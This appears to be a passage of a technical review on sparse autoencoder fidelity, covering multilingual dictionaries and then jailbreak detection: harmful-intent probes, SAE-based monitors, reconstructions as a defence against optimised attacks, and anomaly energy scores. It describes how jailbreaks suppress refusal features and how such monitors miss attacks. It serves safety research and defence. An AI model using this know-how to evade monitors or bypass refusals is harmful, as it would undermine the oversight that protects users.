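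Qian and Scherrer measured the fidelity of three published sets on translation prompts in *Language Defaults Before Content*. Each prompt gave five example translations, then a new sentence and the name of the target language followed by a colon. They reconstructed only the activation at that last position and scored it by

$$1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

This score uses the length of the error rather than its square, so the same error looks worse than it does under explained variance. A score of 0.55 means that the error is 45% as long as the activation, so its squared length is about 20% of the activation's squared length.

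| Dictionaries | Model | Score across layers | Approximate share of squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-4B | 0.90–0.96 | 0.2–1% |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45–0.73 | 7–30% |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26–0.55 | 20–55% |

These measurements cannot establish that the low Llama scores reflect a failure on foreign languages. Qian and Scherrer averaged over language pairs and did not compare the results with ordinary English text. The position they reconstructed is also part of the prompt formatting, which could be hard for a dictionary in any language. The Gemma dictionaries used 100 to 150 features on these activations, whereas the other two were limited to 50.

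Low fidelity limited Qian and Scherrer's experiments. They wanted to test whether a small set of features makes a model answer in English, but could not do so on Llama because no feature they inspected there was specific to a language. In Qwen, reconstruction error overwhelmed the results of a related experiment that split activations into shared and sentence-specific features.

Even the accurate Gemma dictionaries did not make the switch to English easy to find. Replacing the layer 16 activation with one from a prompt that asked for English usually made the model write English. But the 50 most relevant features could rebuild only about half of the squared length of the direction responsible for this switch, and adding or removing hand-checked features produced English in at most 5% of outputs, the same as with no intervention. So a dictionary can reconstruct an activation almost perfectly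 and still spread an important language signal over too many features for a researcher to isolate.

### Paired English-only and multilingual dictionaries

The cleanest way to find the drawbacks of English-only training is to compare two dictionaries that differ only in the language of their training text. Al Ghussin and colleagues trained such pairs in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, for several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. One dictionary in each pair was trained on English Wikipedia and the other on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, including German, Chinese, Maltese and Tibetan. Both used the JumpReLU rule.

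The paper gives the size of each corpus as 2.1 billion tokens, but it also reports 30,000 training steps of 4,096 tokens, which use only about 123 million. If the smaller number is right, the multilingual dictionaries were trained on about 6 million tokens per language, and both kinds of dictionary may have been far from fully trained.

The paper reports no reconstruction error, explained variance, L0 or loss increase for any of these dictionaries. What it compares is steering, that is, how well each dictionary can be used to change the language in which the model writes. For each target language, the team averaged the feature strengths on text in that language and subtracted the average on all other languages. During generation they added a multiple $\alpha$ of this difference $w$ to the feature strengths and decoded the result. Then they added back the original reconstruction error. Because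 the decoder is linear, the reconstruction cancels out:

$$\tilde{x} = W_{\text{dec}}(f + \alpha w) + b_{\text{dec}} + (x - \hat{x}) = x + \alpha W_{\text{dec}}\,w$$

The model therefore receives its original activation plus a fixed shift, however badly the dictionary reconstructs the text. The shift still depends on the dictionary, because $W_{\text{dec}}\,w$ is the average reconstruction in the target language minus the average reconstruction in the others. The experiment thus resembles the earlier test of the refusal direction. It shows whether reconstructions keep the average difference between languages, but not any error common to all the languages, because the subtraction cancels it.

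To measure steering, the team wrote a translation instruction in one language and steered the model towards another. They did this for every combination of 20 languages other than English, with about 1,000 English sentences to translate. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language and two measures of translation quality. SpBLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and COMET is a score from a neural network trained to judge translations.

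| Model and layer | Dictionary | Intended language | SpBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 14 | Multilingual | 54.38% | 24.80 | 73.55 |
| Gemma, layer 14 | English-only | 52.19% | 24.90 | 73.17 |
| Gemma, layer 14 | Gemma Scope | 45.04% | 15.65 | 61.79 |
| Llama, layer 15 | Multilingual | 56.97% | 22.53 | 73.25 |
| Llama, layer 15 | English-only | 60.92% | 21.02 | 71.57 |
| Llama, layer 15 | Llama Scope | 0.10% | 0.00 | 2.72 |

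The differences within each pair are small. In Gemma at layer 14 they could easily be noise, and in Llama the multilingual dictionary gave slightly better translations but reached the intended language less often. The multilingual dictionary's lead in COMET is wider at some other layers, such as Llama's layer 13 (66.27 against 60.44), but at layer 25 the English-only dictionary was well ahead (31.88 against 11.25). Results on a summarisation task were also mixed. The paper concludes that multilingual dictionaries consistently do better on both language control and quality, which is a stronger claim than its results support.

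English-only dictionaries worked surprisingly well, given that they had to build the shift toward Arabic or Korean from features learned on English Wikipedia. Those features must capture much of the average difference between the languages. English Wikipedia contains many foreign names and titles, which may have helped.

The paper partly attributes Llama Scope's failure to steer the model to its English-skewed training text. But a dictionary trained only on English Wikipedia successfully steered the same model at the same layer, so English text can't be the main reason. Another possible cause is the strength of the shift. The team used $\alpha = 5$ for all Llama dictionaries, which may have been too weak or too strong for one with features on a different scale.

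The team has released the dictionaries, so comparing their reconstruction fidelity would take little extra work. Running both dictionaries in each pair on the same German, Hindi and Tibetan text would show how much worse reconstruction is when the training text is only in English.

### A dictionary trained on 61 languages

Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes dictionaries for Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model that covers more than 70 languages. The model comes in four versions, one balanced and three tuned for particular regions. Each version has its own dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 28 of 36, trained on a web corpus balanced across 61 languages.

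The dictionaries explained between 94.3% and 95.0% of the variance across all the languages pooled together, but they could still have failed badly on one language. If they explained 95.5% of the variance in 60 languages and 65% in the one remaining, the pooled figure would still be 95%, assuming equal variance in each. Variance between languages can also inflate the pooled figure. If it made up 30% of the total and the dictionaries captured it perfectly, a pooled figure of 95% would mean they explained an average of only 93% of the variance within languages.

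Cohere Labs broke down the number of active features by language, using about 1,000 sentences from FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in many languages. The balanced version averaged about 645 active features per token in Irish, 398 in Welsh, 218 in Yoruba and Malagasy, 143 in English, 103 in Hindi and 90 in Gujarati. Even without Irish and Welsh, the highest average was 2.4 times the lowest.

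A high L0 does not show that a language is out of distribution, since Irish has a high L0 and was in the dictionaries' training corpus. L0 can vary between languages because these are BatchTopK dictionaries. They averaged 64 active features per token in training, but about 140 with the fixed thresholds used afterwards. With fixed thresholds, an activation that is longer or lies partly along many directions will activate more features, whether or not those features improve the reconstruction.

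A shortage of features for Irish does not seem to be the cause. Cohere Labs classed 226 features as specific to one language, and 93 of them were Irish, even after a correction for how many features Irish activates. Before the correction, Irish accounted for 752 of 941. Counting language-specific features could therefore be a misleading way to judge coverage, because a language that activates many features will seem to have many that are specific to it.

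About 76% of the features fired broadly across languages and scripts, and only 1.4% were specific to one language. This supports the view that sharing features across languages is a property of the model, not only a result of training dictionaries on English. The 76% figure is less certain because the loose thresholds count weak features as firing in many languages.

Without the reconstruction error for each language, we cannot tell whether Irish's many features reconstruct it well or poorly. Gujarati's low count is also ambiguous, since a few features may describe it well, or the right features may be missing or failing to fire.

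### Other reasons why languages differ

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats training data coverage as a separate source of failure. For multilingual text, it lists imbalances in language, script, tokenisation and the frequency of grammatical constructions. These usually change together, so a gap in reconstruction quality between English and Hindi could come from any of them.

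Tokenisation affects the per-token loss even without a dictionary. On translations of the same sentences, Andrylie and colleagues measured a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 40.1 for Llama-3.2-1B in English and 9.9 in Hindi, or losses of 3.7 and 2.3 per token. The model is surely not better at Hindi than at English. The Hindi loss is probably lower because the tokeniser cuts Hindi words into small pieces, and the later pieces of a word are easy to guess. Averaging over tokens gives these easy predictions a lot of weight, so a dictionary could damage the hard ones without changing the average much. Summing the loss increase over whole sentences, on translations of the same text, would make the comparison between languages fairer.

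Cohere Labs tested whether tokenisation explains the differences in L0, the number of active features per token. Across the 61 languages, L0 had only a weak negative correlation (−0.16) with how finely the tokeniser splits the text. Counting active features per character instead of per token still moves Gujarati from last place to around the middle, while Irish stays far above other European languages.

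Script doesn't fully explain the differences either. In Brinkmann and colleagues' table, Japanese scored higher than Finnish and Turkish, which use the same alphabet as English. Finnish and Turkish build long words out of many endings, so word structure and tokenisation may matter more for them. A language with two writing systems, such as Serbian, would allow a direct test of script. Serbian text can be converted from Latin to Cyrillic letters without changing the words, though the tokens would still differ.

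The model's weakness in a language is harder to rule out. If a model represents Yoruba poorly, there may be no compact description for any dictionary to learn. The best control is a dictionary trained on that language for the same model. Koriagin and colleagues retrained a dictionary on Russian, and its success rules out the model as the cause of the original dictionary's poor score in that language.

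Normal feature activity does not guarantee that the model is competent. Tiny Aya sometimes gives fluent but invented answers in Thai, and once described the old capital Ayutthaya as an Indian television actress. Across 30 answers, Cohere Labs found almost no correlation (0.05) between answer quality and the activity of features that mark a text as Thai. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate link, but these features can evidently fire at full strength on invented answers.

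Reconstruction error can also differ between languages when each has its own dictionary. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, trained separate dictionaries for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on spatial puzzles in English, Chinese and Arabic. For puzzles about the relative positions of objects, the squared error was 0.136 in English (288 active features), 0.252 in Arabic (220) and 0.798 in Chinese (268). Two other kinds of puzzle gave the same ranking.

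Chinese had nearly six times the error of English, even though the dictionary was trained on Chinese text. The model's ability does not explain this gap, since the model solved almost as many of these puzzles in Chinese (47.5%) as in English (49%), and far fewer in Arabic (31%). If the same gap appeared with an English-trained dictionary, a researcher might wrongly attribute all of it to a lack of Chinese training text.

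These dictionaries are unusual, however, because An and colleagues trained each on only 300,000 to 420,000 tokens of text generated from templates. All of them explained more than 99.6% of the variance, but this may be weak evidence of good reconstruction in a model of this family. Delisle and Tan found that a few massive activations accounted for almost all the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, so the differences between languages could depend on a handful of tokens.

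The topic can also change along with the language. Web pages in Chinese and English cover different subjects, and the 15-point drop that Koriagin and colleagues report on English-language chemistry shows how much subject matter can affect a score. Brinkmann and colleagues' table has this problem because it uses mC4 web pages. Translated sentences keep the topic fixed, but Cohere Labs points out that they also repeat the same names and technical terms in Latin letters in every language, which may make the languages look more alike than they are in ordinary use.

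Together, these studies report separate fidelity scores for English-trained dictionaries in nine other languages: Chinese, Dutch, Finnish, French, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Russian and Turkish. They report none for any African or South Asian language, or for Korean, Thai or Vietnamese. The only Arabic scores come from the puzzles, with dictionaries trained on Arabic. For Tibetan, the studies report only steering results, and for Maltese, only steering results and a count of active features in Tiny Aya.

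The Tiny Aya dictionaries were trained on a corpus that lacked six African languages the model was built to handle: Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa and Zulu. Cohere Labs writes that the dictionaries cannot represent these languages, but it reports no reconstruction scores for them. Most of the features are shared across languages, so the dictionaries may well reconstruct a good part of an activation from Zulu text.

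## Are jailbreaks and other adversarial prompts reconstructed worse?

Most jailbreaks are in a language that the dictionary's training corpus covers well, so a poor reconstruction would need some other cause. A jailbreak's reconstruction can be worse because its error is larger than on harmless prompts or because it drops the information that marks the request as harmful, and either can happen without the other.

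To see why, suppose a classifier detects harmful requests by measuring activations along a direction $w$. The activation is the reconstruction plus an error $e = x - \hat{x}$, so

$$w^{\top}x = w^{\top}\hat{x} + w^{\top}e$$

Only the part of the error along $w$ affects the classifier. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are equally common, their averages lie 2 units apart along $w$, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.25 in that direction. The variance along $w$ is then about 1.06. If the total variance is 1,000, a dictionary that drops $w$ loses only about 0.1 percentage points of explained variance, but the classifier's accuracy falls from near-perfect to chance. The error could also double on every jailbreak without affecting the classifier, as long as the extra error is at right angles to $w$.

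Whether sparse autoencoders reconstruct jailbreaks worse is essentially untested, as no published study appears to compare reconstruction error or loss recovered on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts of similar length and style. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, found that more features fire on successful jailbreaks than on failed ones, but this comparison includes no harmless prompts, and the number of active features doesn't measure reconstruction error. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses high reconstruction error to flag attacks, but the error comes from an ordinary autoencoder trained only on safe inputs, so the result may not carry over to a sparse autoencoder trained on general text.

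Reconstruction error need not rise on every kind of jailbreak, since fluent role-play may only recombine familiar features. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) also reports that jailbreaks can succeed by suppressing the features on which refusal depends. It tested five models using transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a component's output from its input. An inactive feature leaves nothing for the dictionary to reconstruct, so such a jailbreak could work without producing unusual error.

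### Probes for harmful intent

Researchers have used linear probes to study the loss of information more directly. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Each request's label depends only on the request, so a harmful request is still labelled "harmful" when a jailbreak makes the model comply.

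The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The team added four jailbreaks to the harmful requests. They also turned some harmful-looking texts into innocent tasks, such as counting the words in the text, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting alarming words. The resulting dataset had 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples.

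A separate test set of 3,850 examples took its requests from other collections, used two jailbreaks absent from training, and had different innocent tasks, such as listing synonyms for the key words. The team read activations at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably, and scored the probes by AUROC, with harmful prompts as the positive cases.

| Input to the probe | Prompts like the training data | New datasets and jailbreaks |
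|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single feature | Could not fit the training data | Below the raw activation, but close in some cases after fine-tuning |
| About 20 features | Near-perfect | Distinctly below the raw activation |
| Reconstruction | 0.002 below the raw activation | 0.048 below the raw activation |
| Reconstruction, fine-tuned dictionary | 0.002 below the raw activation | 0.039 below the raw activation |

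Probes that used five or more features closed most of the gap to probes that used the whole activation, but still transferred less well to new prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features would ignore accidental regularities in the training data.

The probe on the reconstruction is the most direct test of lost information. The team does not name the measure behind the differences of 0.048 and 0.039. If it is AUROC, as in their other results, the probe on the reconstruction puts about one in twenty pairs of new prompts in the wrong order, compared with at most one in a thousand for the probe on the raw activation.

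A small drop in AUROC can mean many more missed attacks. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal state without using a sparse autoencoder. On one family of jailbreaks, a detector with an AUROC of 0.942 caught only 11% of attacks with its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms. So if reconstruction lowers a monitor's AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.95, the monitor could miss anything from a few more attacks to most of a family.

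The results do not establish that the dictionary reconstructs new jailbreaks worse than familiar ones. It may do so and lose the evidence of harm, or it may drop the same general signal of harmful intent on every prompt. In the second case, other cues could compensate on the training data but might not hold for new prompts. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would help separate these explanations. If it scored close to 1.0, the reconstructions would still contain the information, but in a form the old probe could not use.

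### What fine-tuning on chat recovered

The original dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and were trained on ordinary documents rather than conversations. Smith and colleagues suspected that this text lacked features specific to real conversations, so they fine-tuned the dictionaries on chat data that included the model's own replies. This closed about half the performance gap between probes on a few features and probes on the raw activation.

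The reconstruction improved much less, with its deficit on new prompts falling by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. Fine-tuning thus seems to have concentrated the evidence of harm in a few features more than it restored what the reconstruction had lost. The refusal-direction test showed a similar distinction, in that the training text strongly affected how many features a dictionary needed to represent refusal.

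Training new dictionaries entirely on chat data worked about as well as fine-tuning. Adding the probes' own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, although one might expect it to help if the problem were only that the dictionaries had never seen such requests. The team warns that the measurements may be too noisy to detect small improvements.

The comparison also slightly favoured the raw activations. While inspecting features, the team noticed that one of the best at separating the two training collections responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final experiments. Without that cleaning, the probe on raw activations might have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on new prompts.

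### Probes on features in other models

A broader benchmark supports the same conclusion, though it measures information loss less directly. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) introduced SAEGuardBench, which compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models. The AUROC figures below come from the benchmark's project page.

| Model | Raw activations | Dictionary features | Difference |
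|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.391 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.213 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.051 |

Rahman reports that the gap persisted across layers, with wider dictionaries and with nonlinear classifiers. Rahman proposes the same cause as in the worked example, that training a dictionary to explain variance puts little penalty on losing a low-variance direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts. In support, Rahman analysed the main directions in a "safety subspace". The second accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction but 58% in the residual (apparently the reconstruction error).

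Lost information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. A linear probe on the reconstruction can always be rewritten as a linear probe on the features:

$$w^{\top}\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w^{\top}d_i) + w^{\top}b_{\text{dec}}$$

The features therefore contain at least as much usable information as the reconstruction. But a probe trained on thousands of features with limited examples may fit accidental patterns. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly below 0.5, the level expected from guessing, which suggests this kind of problem.

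Two of Rahman's other results suggest that the dictionaries represent harm to some extent. A probe given both features and raw activations reached 88% to 106% of the raw probe's performance. In 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten strongest features had a safety-related label. Rahman gives no matching percentage for harmless prompts, so features with these labels may simply be common in all prompts.

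*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a much smaller gap on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Fomin pooled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, harmless prompts and "prompt injections", which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails. Fomin trained each probe on all but one dataset, then tested it on the one left out. Probes on raw activations scored 0.912 and probes on features scored 0.838.

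The gap varied greatly with the type of attack. On a large set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, the probe on features classified 26% of prompts correctly, and the probe on raw activations 63%. On WildJailbreak, which consists mostly of jailbreaks, the probe on features did slightly better (81% against 79%). On a smaller multilingual collection of jailbreaks, it did worse (42% against 56%). Much of the overall gap therefore comes from attacks other than jailbreaks.

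On Gemma 3 27B, classifiers trained on features were more accurate overall than those trained on activations, at 76% against 68%. The encoder computes the features from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. They can only present it in a form that a simple classifier learns more easily. Features can also score lower because their form is harder to learn from, so the accuracy gap is a poor measure of how much information the dictionary has discarded.

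Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that dictionary features did not seem to help, even when training examples were scarce or badly labelled. The weak results on jailbreaks may therefore reflect a general drawback of probes trained on such features. Only the probe trained on the reconstruction directly tests whether information was lost, and that result comes from one layer of one model.

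### Reconstructions as a defence

Another test is to run a model on its reconstructed activations and see whether jailbreaks still work. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) did this in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserting a published sparse autoencoder at one layer of each of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families.

The tests mainly used optimised attacks, in which a program searches for text that makes a particular model comply with a harmful request. With a method that uses the model's gradients, the median success rate was 55% on the unmodified models and 19% with reconstructions in place. With a gradient-free method, it fell from 19% to 10%. According to the main text, the program optimised each attack against the version of the model under test, so the attacks succeeded less often even when they were designed with the reconstructions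 in place.

Attacks optimised on the unmodified Gemma 2 9B succeeded against it about 77% of the time. When reconstructions replaced the activations at layer 20, the attacks' success rate depended on how many features were active, as the next table shows.

| L0 | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

The trend was the same but smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5% of attacks succeeded with 32 or 64 active features and 2.3% with 128 or 256.

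The structure of the reconstruction suggests why fewer features give more protection. Suppose an attack shifts an activation by a small amount $\delta$, without changing the set $A$ of active features. The reconstruction then shifts by

$$\hat{x}(x+\delta) - \hat{x}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{A}\,W_{\text{enc}}^{A}\,\delta$$

where $W_{\text{dec}}^{A}$ and $W_{\text{enc}}^{A}$ contain only the decoder columns and encoder rows of the active features. The rank of this product is at most the number of active features. With 11 of them, the reconstruction can respond to small shifts in at most 11 independent directions, out of 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. Whatever the attack adds in the remaining directions disappears. Larger shifts can switch features on or off, so the formula is only a local approximation.

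Gradients pass through the same narrow product, which may also make a successful attack harder to find. On Llama 3 8B, Saiyed and colleagues found that with the reconstruction in place, successive gradients were more alike (an average cosine similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.50 without it) and the attack's loss was 31% higher. They conclude that the search tends to stagnate. Stagnation cannot be the only cause of the protection, because the method that doesn't use gradients also became less successful.

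The success rate also depended on the layer. In Gemma 2 9B, attacks from the unmodified model succeeded 0.9% of the time with reconstructions at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35, although the rate dipped to 8.1% at layer 30. One plausible reason for the overall rise is that by a late layer the model has already turned the unusual input into an ordinary representation of compliance, which the dictionary can reconstruct.

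Reconstructions could also make the model less safe. With the dictionary at layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, harmful requests with no attack attached succeeded 12.2% of the time, which the paper describes as an increase. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose to 23.9%. At some layers, the reconstruction seems to lose part of what makes the model refuse.

These experiments show that reconstructions can be unfaithful in ways that matter for interpretability. If the original model complies with a jailbreak but the model running on reconstructions refuses, the active features leave out something the jailbreak depends on. Those features alone therefore can't fully explain why the jailbreak works on the original model.

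These results do not show that reconstruction error is larger on jailbreaks. A program tuned each attack to the exact behaviour of one model, so an error of ordinary size might be enough to make the attack fail. Gurnee's test on GPT-2, which replaces each activation with a random vector as far from it as the reconstruction is, would show whether the dictionary removes something specific or any error of that size has the same effect. With very few active features, an attack may also fail because the reconstruction error leaves the model unable to write a useful answer.

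The protection was weaker against jailbreaks that nobody had optimised against the tested model. On 1,500 prompts from existing collections, the average success rate fell from 23% to 16% as scored by one automated judge. As scored by another, it fell only from 45% to 41%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

The size of the effect is also uncertain for optimised attacks. In a separate test on 50 prompts, 34% of attacks on the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B still worked with reconstructions in place, compared with 0% to 7% in the experiments on layers. The paper used two different sets of dictionaries for this model, which may explain some of the difference.

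### Length, position and style

Even a direct measurement of higher error on jailbreaks would be hard to interpret, because jailbreaks differ from ordinary prompts in many ways besides intent. They are often longer, and many surround the request with a role-play scenario or a list of rules, in a style that may be rare in the dictionary's training corpus. The invented errors below, given as shares of the same variance, illustrate how much these differences could matter.

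| | Request alone | Request inside a role-play scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Harmful request | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Comparing the jailbreak with the plain harmless request gives a difference of 0.13. But the scenario alone adds 0.10 to the error on a harmless request, and the harmful topic alone adds 0.02. What remains is specific to the combination:

$$(0.33 - 0.22) - (0.30 - 0.20) = 0.01$$

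A study with only plain harmless prompts as its control would attribute the whole 0.13 to the jailbreak.

There is good evidence that adding harmless context or formatting around a prompt changes a dictionary's output. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 ordinary English prompts and measured the effect on 27 published dictionaries for eight models, comparing features at the same point in the original text. In all 27 dictionaries, extra context and formatting wrappers caused larger recurring changes in feature strength than small edits to wording or punctuation did. The changes also tended to grow with the amount of irrelevant context. Mei and Ma did not measure reconstruction error, but it could plausibly change too.

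The source of the prompts is another confound. In the data that Fomin assembled, a classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from dictionary features with 97% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so identifying one of them was enough to classify its prompts correctly. Of the 50 features with the most weight in the Llama probe, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign when Fomin left out one of the datasets. A comparison of reconstruction error between a jailbreak collection and a collection of tidy instructions could likewise be measuring formatting.

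Harmless prompts from real users are a better control than curated instructions. Tehabsim and colleagues set their detectors' thresholds to give a 5% false alarm rate on curated prompts. One of the detectors raised false alarms on 12% to 27% of harmless messages that people had sent to a chatbot, depending on the model. Ordinary users also write long, odd or badly formatted prompts, and a dictionary may reconstruct those poorly as well.

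Position in the text may matter even when the words are identical. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. Using only the request's own tokens, they selected the features whose strengths changed most consistently. Shifting those features back made four chat models safer, including against kinds of jailbreak they had left out of the selection. For a given loss of general ability, this improved safety more than a similar shift calculated from raw activations.

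*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) repeats the selection on a related Llama model and finds that 21 of the 25 chosen features appeared to track a token's position rather than its content. Shifting those 21 greatly improved the defence against a jailbreak not used in the selection, while shifting the other four had almost no effect. Surrounding a request with other text usually moves it to a later position, so some of the apparent response to a jailbreak may be due to the change in position. Position can also affect reconstruction, as with the GPT-2 dictionaries that failed on text longer than their training sequences.

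The defence could succeed even if the dictionaries reconstruct jailbreaks badly, because Assogba and colleagues add the reconstruction error back after shifting the features, as in the language-steering experiments, so the size of the error doesn't affect the model. Their method already calculates this error, and the request's words are the same in both prompts of each pair, so recording the error on those matched tokens would show how much a jailbreak raises it. Repeating the measurement with harmless requests inside the same jailbreak text would show how much of the rise comes from the surrounding text alone.

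## Can a high reconstruction error serve as a warning signal?

A developer monitoring a language model would like to notice attacks and failures that nobody has described before. Probes on raw activations recognise harmful requests well, but training them requires examples of harm. To use reconstruction error instead, the developer would need no such examples. They would train a sparse autoencoder on ordinary text, record its usual error, and investigate any input with a much larger error.

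A high reconstruction error can warn a developer that an input is unusual, even when the anomaly never occurred in the dictionary's training corpus and the dictionary therefore has no feature for it. The error rises when an activation contains a direction that the dictionary lacks and cannot approximate. It doesn't show why the input is unusual.

### Does sparsity help?

A monitor of this kind encodes and decodes the activation, then uses only the size of the error, not the features. An ordinary dense autoencoder, which compresses the activation through a narrow layer, might therefore work just as well and be simpler to train. The main advantage of a sparse autoencoder could be that interpretability researchers have often already trained one.

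However, the two kinds of autoencoder discard different information. Suppose each activation has only three numbers, and ordinary text mostly produces activations along the first or second axis and occasionally along the third. A sparse autoencoder with one active feature per token can learn all three axes. A linear dense autoencoder with a middle layer of two numbers keeps the plane of the first two axes and drops the third.

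| Activation | Squared length | Squared error, sparse | Squared error, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 0) | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 4) | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Here the sparse autoencoder has a high error on a new combination of common directions, and the dense one has a high error on a rare direction. Real dictionaries allow dozens of active features, so new combinations raise their error much less. The better autoencoder for a warning signal depends on which anomalies the developer is worried about.

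Another option is to ignore the error and look for unusual combinations of features. A jailbreak might combine features that are individually common but rarely fire together. For example, if a feature for bedtime stories fires on 5% of inputs and one for explosives fires on 0.1%, they would fire together on about 50 inputs in a million by chance. If they do so on only one in a million ordinary inputs, an input with both is suspicious, even if the dictionary reconstructs it perfectly.

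The difficulty is the number of possible feature combinations. A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs, and a token with 128 active features contains 8,128 of them. Even harmless text will contain many new pairs, so a detector has to combine evidence from many of them.

A developer could also train the dictionary on all available text, including traffic that may contain attacks, then use a smaller set of trusted text to find which features normally fire. The dictionary could then learn a feature for an attack, and that feature would stand out because it never fires on trusted text. This works only for attacks that are common enough in the traffic for the dictionary to learn a feature for them.

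### An energy score for unusual text

Suresh and colleagues, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combine the error and the features in a single number, which they call the energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median squared error on the dictionary's training set, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ fires. The logarithm gives rare features more weight. A feature that fires on one example in ten has a weight of 2.2, and one that fires on one in a thousand has a weight of 6.9. A feature that fires on more than half of the examples has a negative weight.

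The weights have a basis in probability. If features fired independently, the negative log-probability of seeing exactly the set $A$ of active features would be

$$-\log P(A) = -\sum_i \log(1-p_i) + \sum_{i \in A} \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first sum is the same for every input, so the second ranks inputs by how surprising their set of features is. Suresh and colleagues describe this part of the score as a measure of how many features fire, but their formula multiplies each weight by the feature's strength. An input can therefore score highly because the usual features fire more strongly than normal.

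To be sure the test inputs were unfamiliar, they trained a small version of GPT-2 (25 million parameters) from scratch on TinyStories, whose machine-written stories should contain no spelling mistakes. They trained ReLU dictionaries on the same stories, then misspelled a chosen share of the words by swapping neighbouring letters, substituting a nearby key or changing capitalisation. The model read text one character at a time, so the misspellings did not change how the text was split into tokens. Such changes are a common confound in tests of this kind.

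As the share of misspelled words rose from none to all, the number of distinct features that fired at least once in the text rose by nearly 30% at layer 6. This total can rise even if L0, the number of features active per token, stays the same, because a text with more varied tokens can activate more features overall.

The energy score rose as well. Suresh and colleagues also tried Shakespeare and modern poetry, and repeated the spelling test on Llama 3.1 8B with a published dictionary for layer 19.

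| Model | Text | Mean energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | Clean stories | 527.9 |
| Small GPT-2 | Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Small GPT-2 | Stories with half the words misspelled | 568.7 |
| Small GPT-2 | Shakespeare | 600.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean stories | 771.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stories with 80% of words misspelled | 858.9 |

The ranking is plausible, since Shakespeare is further from children's stories than modern poetry is. In Llama, the scores of clean and misspelled text overlapped more, which Suresh and colleagues attribute to the model's much broader training data. The dictionary may also have contributed, because it was trained on LMSYS conversations, in which people presumably often misspell words.

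The GPT-2 experiment can't separate these two explanations because the model and its dictionaries were trained on the same stories, so misspelled text was new to both.

To test the score as a detector, Suresh and colleagues compared it with two older measures. One is entropy, which measures uncertainty. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the mean $\mu$ of ordinary activations, relative to their covariance $\Sigma$:

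$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

This distance gives most weight to directions in which ordinary activations hardly vary. A linear dense autoencoder would drop those same directions, so this distance is the closest of the measures tested to a dense autoencoder's error. The table gives the AUROC for telling misspelled stories from clean ones.

| Score | 20% of words misspelled | 80% of words misspelled |
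|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

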